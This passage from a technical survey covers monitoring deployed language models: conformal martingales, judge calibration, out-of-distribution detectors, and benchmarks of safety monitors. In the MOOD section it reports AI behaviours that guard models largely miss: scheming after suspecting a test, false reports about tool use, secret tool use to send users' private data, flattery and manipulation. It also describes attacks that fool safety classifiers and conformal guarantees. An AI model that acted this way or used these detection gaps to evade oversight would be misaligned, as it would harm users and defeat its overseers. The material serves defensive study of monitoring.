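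Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step supplied one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. After 200 steps they introduced harder questions, and at step 280 the average error rate passed the allowed level. The alarm came around step 530 with labels alone and around step 500 with a judge. The strongest judge, GPT-4.1, moved the alarm up to step 450 when the software adjusted η, while the weakest judge with η fixed at 1 barely improved on labels alone. The tests generally allowed a false-alarm rate of 25%, so an operator who wants 5% can expect longer delays.

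On photographs with increasing noise, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only labels raised its alarm at about step 800. A label-free monitor, similar in principle to the one by Amoukou and colleagues, raised no alarm during the test.

| Monitor | Labels needed after launch | Conditions for the false-alarm limit | Reported result |
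|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled random sample | Some, continuously | Independent cases, random sampling | Alarm about 250 labels after the error rate passed the limit |
| Labelled sample plus judge (Zhang and colleagues) | Some, continuously | The same; the judge may be poor | Alarm about 170 to 220 labels after the limit in the same test, with a reasonably good judge |
| Error predictor (Amoukou and colleagues) | None | The share of flagged answers that are right must not grow | 48% of harmful shifts detected in census data |

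These results favour labelling a small random sample, even if the operator can label only 20 answers a day. Adding a judge lets the operator get more information from the same labels. The label-free test cannot replace the sample, but it is a useful early warning where the right answers arrive months later, as in credit scoring.

### Finding the cause with several monitors

An operator who detects a change also wants to know what to repair. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) runs several martingales at once, each on a different feature of the system. Its main example is a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. A noisy camera changes the images, while a new airport also changes the aircraft's path, so the paper monitors the images and the estimated position separately.

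Each monitor trains a small neural network to guess which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time on average. A correct guess multiplies the monitor's wealth, its running measure of evidence for a change, by 1.46, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 100, which takes at least 13 correct guesses. With a noisy camera, the alarm came after about 15 samples on average, compared with 38 for a conventional conformal martingale.

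The first monitor to raise an alarm indicates the cause. It was correct every time for camera noise and for the new airport, and 89% of the time for a change in brightness, which had its own monitor. The order matters because other monitors often raise alarms later. With camera noise, the image monitor took about 16 samples to raise an alarm and the position monitor took about 26, so an operator who checked late would find both in alarm.

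The right diagnosis made a large difference to the repair. The table gives the mean squared error in the aircraft's estimated position and heading, which was 0.17 before the shift:

| Cause | No repair | Repair for the other cause | General retraining | Correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 0.885 | 0.428 | 0.549 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.430 | 0.225 |

For the assistant, the operator could monitor question embeddings, retrieved documents and answer lengths separately. This works only for causes that the operator has thought of and can link to a feature. Because these monitors use no labels, they can locate a change but can't show that it is harmful.

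### WATCH: weights for mild shifts and alarms for the rest

*WATCH* uses labels and adjusts for changes in the mix of inputs. It starts with an ordinary conformal martingale on scores that depend on the right answer, such as the distance between a prediction and the true value. A second martingale uses only the inputs, measuring how far each one lies from its nearest neighbours. When the second martingale passes a threshold, the software starts reweighting the calibration cases to resemble the new inputs.

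If dose questions rise from 10% to 20% of the total, each dose question in the calibration set gets a weight of 2 and every other question a weight of 0.89. The rank of a new score is then the weighted share of calibration scores on one side of it. If the assistant handles each kind of question as before, the weighted ranks are spread evenly and the main martingale does not tend to grow. In practice the right weights are unknown, so a classifier estimates them by learning to tell old inputs from new ones.

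Reweighting can't help if the calibration set contains nothing like the new inputs. If it has no hospital questions, there is nothing to give a larger weight to. It also can't help if the right answers have changed. In both cases the main martingale can grow, and the inputs-only martingale helps to tell them apart:

| Inputs-only martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No shift detected |
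| Alarm | Quiet | Mild covariate shift, which the weights have absorbed |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs too far from the calibration data |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

In a test on US medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 cases in a way that did not reduce coverage. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. In a test on photographs, the weighted martingale did not respond to slight brightening, responded to moderate brightening without raising an alarm, and raised an alarm when the brightening was strong and affected 70% of the images.

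They also compared detection delays for concept shifts, with a lifetime false-alarm rate of 1% for each method:

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Tracking the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

This seems to contradict the finding that martingales miss harmful shifts, but *WATCH* ranks new scores together with a full calibration set, while Podkopaev and Ramdas gave their martingales at most 100 unshifted points in the sudden-shift tests. The weights do not explain the speed, since ordinary martingales were just as fast. Detecting a change in the scores, as a martingale does, is also easier than establishing that coverage has fallen, as the error tracker must. When both methods controlled the average time until a false alarm instead, the gap nearly disappeared for two datasets (102 against 111 cases,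 and 156 against 154).

Alarms from both martingales do not identify the cause. The inputs may be too far from the calibration data, the inputs and the right answers may have changed together, or the classifier may have estimated the weights badly. The false-alarm limit assumes accurate weights. It also rests on a theorem that Prinster and colleagues corrected in 2026, after a review assisted by the AI model Claude Opus 5 found a missing condition: a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The setting they use in practice meets this condition, so their experimental results remain valid.

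In the example where the assistant gets more dose questions, the weighted martingale would raise no alarm even though the error rate had risen to 12%. *WATCH* can treat such a shift as harmless because it applies the same weights to its prediction sets, which then adapt to the new mix. An operator who runs the weighted martingale but leaves the gate's threshold unchanged would get no warning that the guarantee has failed. The method also needs a label for every case it ranks, and its experiments covered tabular data and images, not language models.

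### When a judge model supplies the labels

Many operators use a judge model to mark most answers, and the judge can stop being reliable. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) distinguishes this from a distribution shift. For example, if a new version of the assistant writes longer answers to the same questions and the judge favours longer answers, the marks will rise even if the answers are no better.

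Their method first calibrates the judge. On a small set of answers with trusted labels, it fits a curve that converts the judge's score, and optionally the length of the answer, into the expected label. For each later answer with a trusted label, the residual is

trusted label − label predicted from the judge's score

On the original system, the residuals average zero. For a new system, the operator obtains trusted labels for a small random sample and tests whether the average residual is still zero. If it is, the old calibration can stay in use; otherwise, the operator has to recalibrate the judge or stop reporting an error rate based on it.

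Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 real user prompts with five versions of an assistant. The calibration from the base version carried over to a near-copy, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a version designed to be unhelpful, whose answers scored 0.31 lower on average than the calibrated judge predicted. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, not from people, so the experiment shows that the test can detect disagreement between two models. A bias that GPT-5 shares with the judge would not appear in the residuals.

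*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to test judges that decide whether a response is harmful. Half the responses in the data were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On responses to plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for the model Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% for Gemma-27-B. An operator who had checked this judge on one model would have learned little about its accuracy on the other.

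Passing the test is weak evidence if the sample is small. In the earlier example, the judge's error rate was 5 points too low on 100 labelled answers. The standard error of that difference is 2.6 points, so the difference falls just short of significance at the 5% level and the judge would pass. With the same difference on 400 labels, the judge would clearly fail. The operator should therefore use the confidence interval for the average residual to check whether the largest plausible bias would push the error rate above 10%.

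An average of zero can also hide errors that cancel out. A judge that is too lenient on dose questions and too strict on general knowledge may pass, but its estimate will be wrong as soon as the mix of questions changes. Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the answers into ten groups by score and checking the residuals in each. The assistant's operator would also want to check them by topic, with enough dose questions in the sample for a useful result.

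## Flagging a single input that the calibration data do not cover

Monitors need evidence from many questions, so the assistant may answer dozens from the hospital before a monitor raises an alarm. Checking each question as it arrives could let the assistant decline those that its calibration data do not cover.

For a single question, the operator can use the conformal p-value to test only whether the score would be unusual for a question from the calibration source. This test cannot confirm or refute exchangeability, which is a property of a whole sequence. If the assistant declines every question with a p-value of 5% or less, it also declines about 5% of the questions that do come from that source.

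The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and Bates and colleagues point out that an operator has only one. With 199 calibration scores, one set in 20 leads to a false-alarm rate above 7.8%, and with 1,999 scores, one in 20 leads to a rate above 5.8%. Bates and colleagues also derive stricter p-values that stay valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%.

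Combining the p-values of many single questions does not produce a sound monitor for the stream. Fisher's method, the usual way to combine independent p-values, fails because these p-values all depend on the same calibration set. The correlation between any two is tiny, about 0.002 with 500 calibration scores, but its effect grows with the number of p-values combined. If the operator combines 1,500 of them and aims for a 5% false-alarm rate, the true rate is about 20.5%.

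### SConU: declining questions that are too uncertain

*SConU* (Selective Conformal Uncertainty; Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of this kind to decide which questions should get a prediction set. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities over the answer options, and computes a conformal p-value by counting the calibration questions that are at least as uncertain as the new question. If the p-value is at or below a chosen level δ, the system declines to answer.

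A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts only the calibration questions on which the method succeeds. To test each question, it builds a prediction set from the other calibration questions and checks whether that set contains the right answer. The reasoning is that a question on which the method failed is poor evidence that the method can handle another one just as uncertain.

Suppose there are 499 calibration questions, and 60 of them are at least as uncertain as the new one. SConU's p-value is (60 + 1)/(499 + 1), or 0.122. If the prediction sets contain the right answer for only 25 of those 60, SConU-Pro's p-value is (25 + 1)/(499 + 1), or 0.052. With δ at 10%, SConU accepts the question and SConU-Pro rejects it.

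Wang and colleagues state that both numbers are valid p-values, which means that an ordinary question has at most a 10% chance of getting a value of 10% or lower. This can't be true in general for SConU-Pro. If no two scores are equal, SConU already declines exactly 10% of ordinary questions in this example, and SConU-Pro's value is never higher than SConU's and is often lower. Suppose 10% of the calibration prediction sets miss the right answer. SConU-Pro then declines about 11% of ordinary questions if the misses are equally common at every level of uncertainty, and about 20% if they all fall on the most uncertain questions.

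Both versions also reject some good inputs by design. Wang and colleagues set δ equal to the permitted share of prediction sets that miss the right answer, so a looser guarantee makes the filter stricter. With the 28% limit in their main cross-subject experiment, SConU rejects about 28% of ordinary questions, including many that the model could have handled. An operator could choose a much smaller δ, since the two numbers do not have to match.

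### The lowest manageable risk level

For a free-form question, a prediction set can contain only answers that the model has produced. If none of its sampled answers is right, no threshold can help. SConU therefore calculates the lowest error rate that an operator can promise:

minimum risk level = (calibration questions with no right answer among the samples) / (all calibration questions + 1)

If the model's samples contain no right answer for 60 of the 499 calibration questions, the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed is 60/500, or 12%. The operator then cannot guarantee an error rate of at most 10% without drawing more samples or using a better model.

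Some earlier methods avoided the problem by removing such questions from the calibration set. But similar questions still arrive in use, so the remaining calibration questions are too easy to be representative. Wang and colleagues keep the difficult questions in the set and accept the higher minimum. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, the highest minimum for any subject was 27.2%. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B on the easier MMLU benchmark, the minimum ranged from 0 to 5.1% across subjects.

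### Results within and across subjects

Wang and colleagues first tested SConU within single subjects of MMLU-Pro. They split each subject's questions at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table shows the miss rate, the share of prediction sets without the right answer, for a promised limit of 10%:

| Model and subject | Average miss rate, no filter | Average miss rate, SConU | Standard deviation, no filter (points) | Standard deviation, SConU (points) |
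|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B, health | 10.2% | 9.4% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B, economics | 10.0% | 9.7% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, health | 9.6% | 9.8% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, economics | 9.5% | 9.2% | 3.6 | 2.4 |

They interpret the splits above 10% as evidence that exchangeability fails even within a subject, but a random split makes the two halves exchangeable by construction. With 250 questions in each half, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. This is close to the unfiltered figure in three of the four rows, so the filter had little to correct.

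Without the filter, when the calibration questions came from psychology, Llama-3.1-8B's miss rate exceeded the 28% limit for most of the other 13 subjects and reached 83% for mathematics. SConU reduced the mathematics figure to 15%. Some other combinations of subjects still slightly exceeded the limit, but SConU-Pro brought those within it too.

The improvement came largely from declining to answer. Without the filter, the prediction set contained the right answer for only 17% of the mathematics questions. After filtering, it did for 85% of those that remained. If the filter left the sets themselves unchanged, it must have removed at least 80% of the mathematics questions. Declining that many may well be the right response to an unfamiliar subject, but users would notice it.

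SConU may add nothing to the question-answering assistant. The gate with the Clopper-Pearson bound already declines the 17% of questions with the highest semantic entropy, so a SConU filter that used the same score with δ at 10% would decline no additional questions. A useful second check has to measure something other than semantic entropy.

### Wrong answers that look certain

SConU flags only questions with unusually high uncertainty. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is 0 and the question's p-value is 1, the highest possible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two questions can have the same uncertainty even when the model gets one right and the other wrong.

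Models are often wrong even when all their sampled answers to a question have the same meaning. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates for such questions. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 44% of them in a Chinese set of factual questions and on 25% in TriviaQA. ERNIE-21B-A3B was wrong on 23% and 14%, respectively.

Ma and colleagues propose semantic energy, a score that can still vary when the answers agree. A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. The conversion keeps the differences between the logits but loses their overall level, which may reflect how familiar the model is with the material. Semantic energy is the average negative logit of the tokens in the answers, so higher values mean more uncertainty.

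On the questions with full agreement, semantic energy helped somewhat. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, was 59% to 67%. Guessing gives 50%, as does semantic entropy when it is always 0. Ma and colleagues caution that training does not determine the overall level of the logits, so they are only a rough guide to what a model knows.

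A second model may be more useful. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all repeated the model's wrong answer. In the Qwen and Llama models they tested, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. However, different models tended to make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one.

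Tan and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise errors from the internal activations of the model that gave the answer. They then added a second probe on the activations of another model that had read the same answer. The table gives the AUROC across four models and two datasets:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
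| Probe on the answering model, trained on the other dataset | 86–92% | 69–79% |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 89–95% | 79–88% |

Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing on self-consistent errors because, by definition, the assistant gives the same wrong answer every time, while its right answers sometimes vary. The probes need labelled examples of errors, and their accuracy can fall on new material. Even so, an operator who can run a second model would get a check that doesn't depend on the assistant's consistency.

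### What filtering does to the guarantee

A coverage guarantee holds only on average, so a filter that declines some questions can raise or lower the miss rate among the rest. Suppose prediction sets miss the right answer on 10% of ordinary questions, and the filter declines the most uncertain 10%. If 30% of the declined questions would have been misses, the miss rate among the rest falls to 7.8%. But uncertain questions often get large sets, which may nearly always contain the right answer. If only 2% of the declined questions would have been misses, the rate among the rest rises to 10.9%. In the worst case, none of them would have been misses, and the rate rises to 11.1%. That worst case is 39% if the permitted miss rate and the share declined (δ) are both 28%.

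Other kinds of selection can raise the error rate more. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset in which the nominal miss rate was 1%. Scientists would naturally focus on compounds whose prediction set contained only the label "active", but more than 30% of those sets were wrong.

Jin and Ren's remedy is to calibrate on questions that would have passed the same filter. The software applies the filter to each calibration question as if it had arrived in place of the new one, and keeps those that pass. If 440 of 499 questions pass, the software sets the threshold from those 440, and the coverage guarantee then holds for new questions that pass the filter. SConU instead keeps the whole calibration set, including the questions it would have declined.

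This remedy still assumes that the new questions come from the calibration source. The mathematics questions that passed SConU's filter had uncertainty levels that are normal for psychology questions, but that doesn't make them exchangeable with psychology questions.

### Empty prediction sets

For multiple-choice questions, an empty prediction set can serve as a warning. The set is empty when no option's probability reaches the cutoff. At 90% coverage, this means that the model gives even its most probable option less probability than it gave the right answer on about 90% of the calibration questions. An empty set always misses the right answer, so if the questions are exchangeable, at most 10% of sets can be empty on average. The operator can count the empty sets without labels.

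*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) reports an extreme example. Six language models sorted network traffic into five categories, one normal and four kinds of attack. Li trained and calibrated each model on one dataset and tested it on another, then swapped the datasets, using 2,000 samples per test. On traffic from the dataset used for calibration, about 4% of the prediction sets were empty. On the other dataset, 96% to 100% were empty in each of the 12 tests, and no set contained the right category.

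Two of the models still ranked the right category first for 77% and 78% of the samples in one direction. But they had been almost certain about familiar traffic, so calibration had set a very strict cutoff. In one test of Qwen-3 32B, an option needed a probability of 98.8% to enter the set, and the right category never got more than 86.6%.

A less strict cutoff can hide the same kind of shift. Suppose the assistant was often unsure during calibration, so an option needs a probability of only 20% to be included in the set. With four options, at least one has 25% or more, so no set can be empty. A model that is confidently wrong about new material doesn't produce empty sets either. In one of Li's tests, 4.3% of the sets were not empty, and all of those non-empty sets contained only wrong categories.

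The warning also weakens when only part of the traffic changes. If 4% of sets are normally empty, the assistant produces about 40 empty sets per 1,000 questions. If 5% of questions come from the hospital and all of them lead to empty sets, the number rises to 88. If only a fifth of the hospital questions do, it rises to 48, which is within normal day-to-day variation.

### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance

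An out-of-distribution detector measures how unfamiliar an input is, which may differ from how uncertain the model is about its answer. Common detectors use perplexity or Mahalanobis distance.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token) )

T is the number of tokens, and p(token) is the probability the model gave each token after reading the earlier ones. If every token has probability 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A model trained on familiar conversations should predict similar ones well, so a high perplexity suggests unfamiliar text.

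Because perplexity is an average, a short unusual passage may barely change it. Suppose every token in a 200-token conversation has a probability of 1/4, which gives a perplexity of 4. If 10 of the tokens have a probability of 1/1,000 instead, the perplexity rises only to 5.3. If 100 of the tokens have a probability of 1/16 instead, it rises to 8, although each of those tokens is much less surprising.

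Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average of a reference sample, relative to how much the sample varies in that direction:

distance = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is a list of numbers that describes the new input, μ is the average of the reference sample, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which measures how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Suppose the standard deviation across ordinary questions is 10 words for length and 1 for the number of drug names, and the two are unrelated. A question that is 10 words longer than average then has a distance of 1, while one with 10 more drug names than average has a distance of 10.

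x is usually a neural network's internal activations, so the result depends on which differences the network has learned to represent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The classifier's training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for the two overlapped.

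*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) compared 38 classifiers that read the harmfulness of a prompt from the activations of 15 language models. Activations at the end of the prompt became less informative under distribution shift. In every model, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harmful prompts better than the original version of Latent Guard, an activation-based monitor.

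### The MOOD benchmark

It is hard to test whether a safety monitor can recognise new kinds of misbehaviour, because commercial guard models may have seen almost every known kind in training. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on restricted data. Their benchmark is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

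The guard models learned from about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour from this training set and used them for testing:

- answers to jailbreak prompts
- false reports that a software tool worked when it was missing or had failed
- secret use of tools, for example to send a user's private data to others
- insecure program code
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning shows that it suspects a test and plans harm for later
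- extreme flattery
- attempts to control the user

They tried four types of detector. An ensemble took the highest score from five guard models, in the hope that their scores would differ on unfamiliar cases. A perplexity detector used a language model trained on the safe conversations. A Mahalanobis detector measured how far the guard model's activations lay from those for safe conversations. An instruction-tuned model read each conversation and estimated its own certainty about whether the assistant had behaved well.

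To combine a guard model with a detector, Feng and colleagues added the two scores, giving the detector as much weight as possible without reducing recall on familiar unsafe conversations. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor catches. They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. With monitors built on the Gemma 2 9B model, recall was:

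| Misbehaviour | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Control of the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
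| Reported average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The reported averages also include familiar unsafe conversations, for which recall was about 91%. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, average recall rose from 31.3% for the guard model to 39.2% with both detectors. The gain was uneven, and three of the seven kinds remained almost undetectable.

The other two detectors performed worse. The five guard models in the ensemble gave nearly the same scores, so their reported average was 37.1%, slightly below a single guard's. Adding the instruction-tuned model's uncertainty to the guard gave 41.2%.

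Perplexity averages over tokens, which explains some of the pattern. Flattery makes many words slightly surprising, while a false report about a tool may differ from an honest one in only a few words.

Feng and colleagues also compared adding detectors to a small model with using a larger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard model about 20 times larger with no detectors. The smaller model with detectors caught more scheming (43% against 25%) but fewer attempts to control the user (74% against 86%). In the Gemma 2 family, however, the largest guard model alone had a higher average recall (40.4%) than the smallest model with both detectors (34.8%).

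The gain also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. With a false-alarm limit of 0.5% instead of 1%, adding both detectors to Gemma 2 9B raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%.

More varied training data may not solve the problem either. Feng and colleagues added six of the seven kinds to the training data and tested on the seventh. This helped substantially when the seventh kind was scheming or secret tool use. For most other kinds, the resulting model caught about as many cases as several guards combined, each trained on one extra kind.

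### Unfamiliar but harmless inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs also flags harmless ones. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which the training data did not cover. The guard model alone flagged none of them. A monitor that combined it with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and one that combined it with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. After the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data, the second monitor flagged 7.6%, and its average recall for misbehaviour did not change.

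A prompt in another language does not always cause this problem. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) also flags prompts that differ from a sample of safe ones, but it compares their meanings. Its detector, trained only on safe English text, worked in more than 14 languages without retraining. This is probably because a good embedding model places a sentence close to its translation, while the activations of MOOD's guard model changed with the language.

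Adding 20 hospital questions to the assistant's reference data might stop the detector from flagging such questions, but it would not change the gate's threshold. Before adding them, the operator should check the error rate on hospital questions.

To use such a detector with a known false-alarm rate, the operator can turn its distances into conformal p-values:

1. Collect embeddings of questions from the calibration period, which need no labels, and split them at random into two halves.
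2. Use one half to calculate the average and the covariance matrix.
3. Calculate the distances of the questions in the other half. The questions used in step 2 would look too close, because the average and the covariance matrix were fitted to them.
4. Rank each new question's distance among those from step 3, and pass the question to a person if its p-value is 1% or less.

At 1,000 questions a day, the check sends about ten ordinary questions to a person. If unfamiliar questions are rare, most of the flagged ones will be ordinary. The check can catch a hospital question that the assistant would answer confidently and wrongly, if its embedding differs enough from those of familiar questions. Like the label-free monitors, it can't catch a familiar question whose right answer has changed.

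## Detecting adversarial inputs that break the guarantee

Suppose 8% of the assistant's accepted answers to ordinary users are wrong, which is within the guaranteed limit of 10%. Someone who knows which questions produce wrong answers can send only those and get a wrong answer every time. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because questions chosen for their effect are not exchangeable with the calibration questions.

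Such an attack may hardly change the overall error rate. If the assistant returns 1,000 answers a day and 80 are wrong, ten successful attacks raise the error rate from 8% to 8.9%, which is still within the limit. A daily random sample of 50 labelled answers would include one of the ten only about every other day. Ten scores in 1,000 also change the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance by at most about 0.01, which is far too little to trigger an alarm.

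### When other speakers change the score

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, studied an attack that leaves the question unchanged. They had four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions alone, and used the results to calibrate prediction sets for 90% coverage. The models then saw the same questions together with a conversation in which all the other speakers gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell to 73.9%. It was about 94% when the other speakers gave mixed answers or all gave the right one. In a larger test with six models and seven kinds of task, unanimous wrong answers reduced coverage to 69.8%.

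Suppose calibration produces a rule that includes every option with a probability of at least 0.42 in the prediction set. When the model sees only the question, it gives the right option 0.55, so the set includes it. After reading the conversation, the model gives the right option 0.25 and the wrong one 0.70, so the set contains only the wrong option. Hu and Su call this a score-mechanism shift. The question and its right answer stay the same, but the context changes how the model scores the options. A system that should pass uncertain questions to a person can become confident enough to return the wrong answer instead.

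The loss of coverage can be counted question by question:

loss = share of questions whose right answer drops out of the set − share whose right answer enters it

In the first of three runs, the sets for 1,000 questions would have included 901 right answers without the conversation. With it, 198 of those were lost and 32 others were added, leaving 735, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points. The 32 gains probably come from questions on which the model alone was almost certain of a wrong option. The other speakers lower the probability of that option, and some of that probability shifts to the right one.

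An operator can do the same count on the assistant's calibration questions without new labels, because the right answers are already known. The model answers each question twice, once with the added context and once without. If the flows are as large as in this study, 500 questions are enough to estimate the net loss with a standard error of about two points. This works for contexts that the operator can reproduce, such as a new system prompt or a set of retrieved documents, but not for contexts that an attacker has not yet written.

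### A small loss on average and a large one in a subgroup

Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities to form a single predictor. Its coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%, but the loss was very uneven. The table sorts the questions by the probability that the predictor gave the right answer before it saw the conversation:

| Questions | Coverage without the conversation | Coverage with unanimous wrong speakers |
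|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| Second tenth | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Next fifth | 100% | 70.7% |
| Next three tenths | 100% | 84.3% |
| Highest three tenths | 100% | 97.3% |

The second tenth is the most vulnerable because its right answers barely qualify for the set, so a small drop in probability is enough to exclude them. These figures are rough because the test used only about 300 questions, or about 30 per tenth, and coverage in the second tenth varied by some 20 points between random splits of the data.

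An attack on a vulnerable subgroup can sharply reduce its coverage without much effect on the average. When Hu and Su attacked only 10% of the questions, coverage on those fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 86.0%. An operator who labels 50 random cases a day and bets on the error rate, as described earlier, would need about 375 labels, or more than a week, to detect a miss rate of 14%. If the attack affected only 1% of the questions, the miss rate would rise to about 10.4%, and detection would take about 34,000 labels, or nearly two years.

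### Why input tests and reweighting don't help

A monitor that compares question embeddings detects no change here, because the questions are the same. Neither does an out-of-distribution detector that takes only the question as input. Weighted conformal prediction, which reweights the calibration cases as *WATCH* does, also makes no difference, because every question is as common as before and so gets a weight of 1.

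If the operator treated the conversation as part of the input, the inputs would differ from the calibration data, and a monitor run on the whole prompt might detect the difference. But reweighting would still fail, because it requires a stable distribution of attacked prompts, and an attacker can change the conversation at any time.

Hu and Su did not test any detectors, but their results suggest one possible warning sign that needs no labels, which is a drop in the share of sets that contain a single answer. For the combined predictor, that share was 44.6% without the conversation and 9.2% when every question came with it. With 10% of the questions under attack, the share would fall to about 41%, and the drop would be smaller if the attacked questions already had larger sets. An operator would probably miss such a small change.

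A more direct check is to ask the model the question again without the other speakers and compare the two answers. Hu and Su list such a detector as future work. It would roughly double the computation for each answer and would also flag every case where the other speakers had rightly corrected the model.

### Ranking models with a stress test

Some models resist this pressure much better than others. To compare them before deployment, Hu and Su propose a stress test that measures how often a model abandons a right answer after other speakers unanimously give a wrong one. They call this share the answer-flip rate. The table gives coverage under pressure when each model has its own threshold:

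| Model | Average probability of the right answer, alone | Answer-flip rate | Coverage under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.753 | 16% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.612 | 31% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.583 | 49% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.765 | 76% | 61% |

Gemma and Qwen were about equally confident when they answered alone, but they were at opposite ends of the table. Across six models, the rank correlation between the flip rate and coverage under pressure was −0.89 on two benchmarks and −0.71 on seven kinds of task. Accuracy without pressure was a poor predictor of coverage under pressure, with correlations of −0.20 in one case and +0.37 in the other. Large models can also have low coverage under pressure. For example, it was 63% for Qwen2.5-32B, the most confident model in the study.

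The stress test can use a different kind of task from the deployment. Hu and Su measured the flip rate on one task and used it to rank the models' coverage on another, and the correlation had the right sign in 35 of 42 pairings. All the pairings reuse the same six models, so they are weaker evidence than 42 separate tests. Hu and Su recommend the test only for ranking models and do not propose a flip rate below which a model is safe.

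A model that ranks well can still do poorly on a subgroup of questions. Gemma's overall coverage stayed at 90%, but coverage on its second tenth of questions fell from 87% to 71%. The models all date from 2024, so an operator should run the test on the model in use.

### Disagreement between two classifiers

An attack that fools one classifier often fails against another. Leong used this to detect attacks on the safety classifier DeBERTa, whose own score monitor had missed nearly all of them. The warning sign is the difference between DeBERTa's score and that of a second classifier that the attack did not target:

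disagreement = |second classifier's score − first classifier's score|

If DeBERTa gives a harmful prompt a score of 0.02 and the second classifier gives it 0.90, the disagreement is 0.88. Leong set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of disagreement on clean inputs, so about 5% of clean inputs raise false alarms.

DeBERTa rated 49 of 100 attacked prompts as safe, including two it had rated as safe before the attack. Comparing its ratings with Llama Guard's flagged 37 of the 49 (75.5%), and comparing them with Text-Moderation's flagged 46 (93.9%), even though Text-Moderation is the same type of small model as DeBERTa. At least one of the two comparisons flagged 48. When Leong added random text of the same length instead of an attack, the Llama Guard comparison flagged only 12.2%, so strange text alone does not explain its higher rate on attacks. These rates are imprecise because they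 come from only 49 prompts, and the 95% interval for Llama Guard runs from 62% to 85%.

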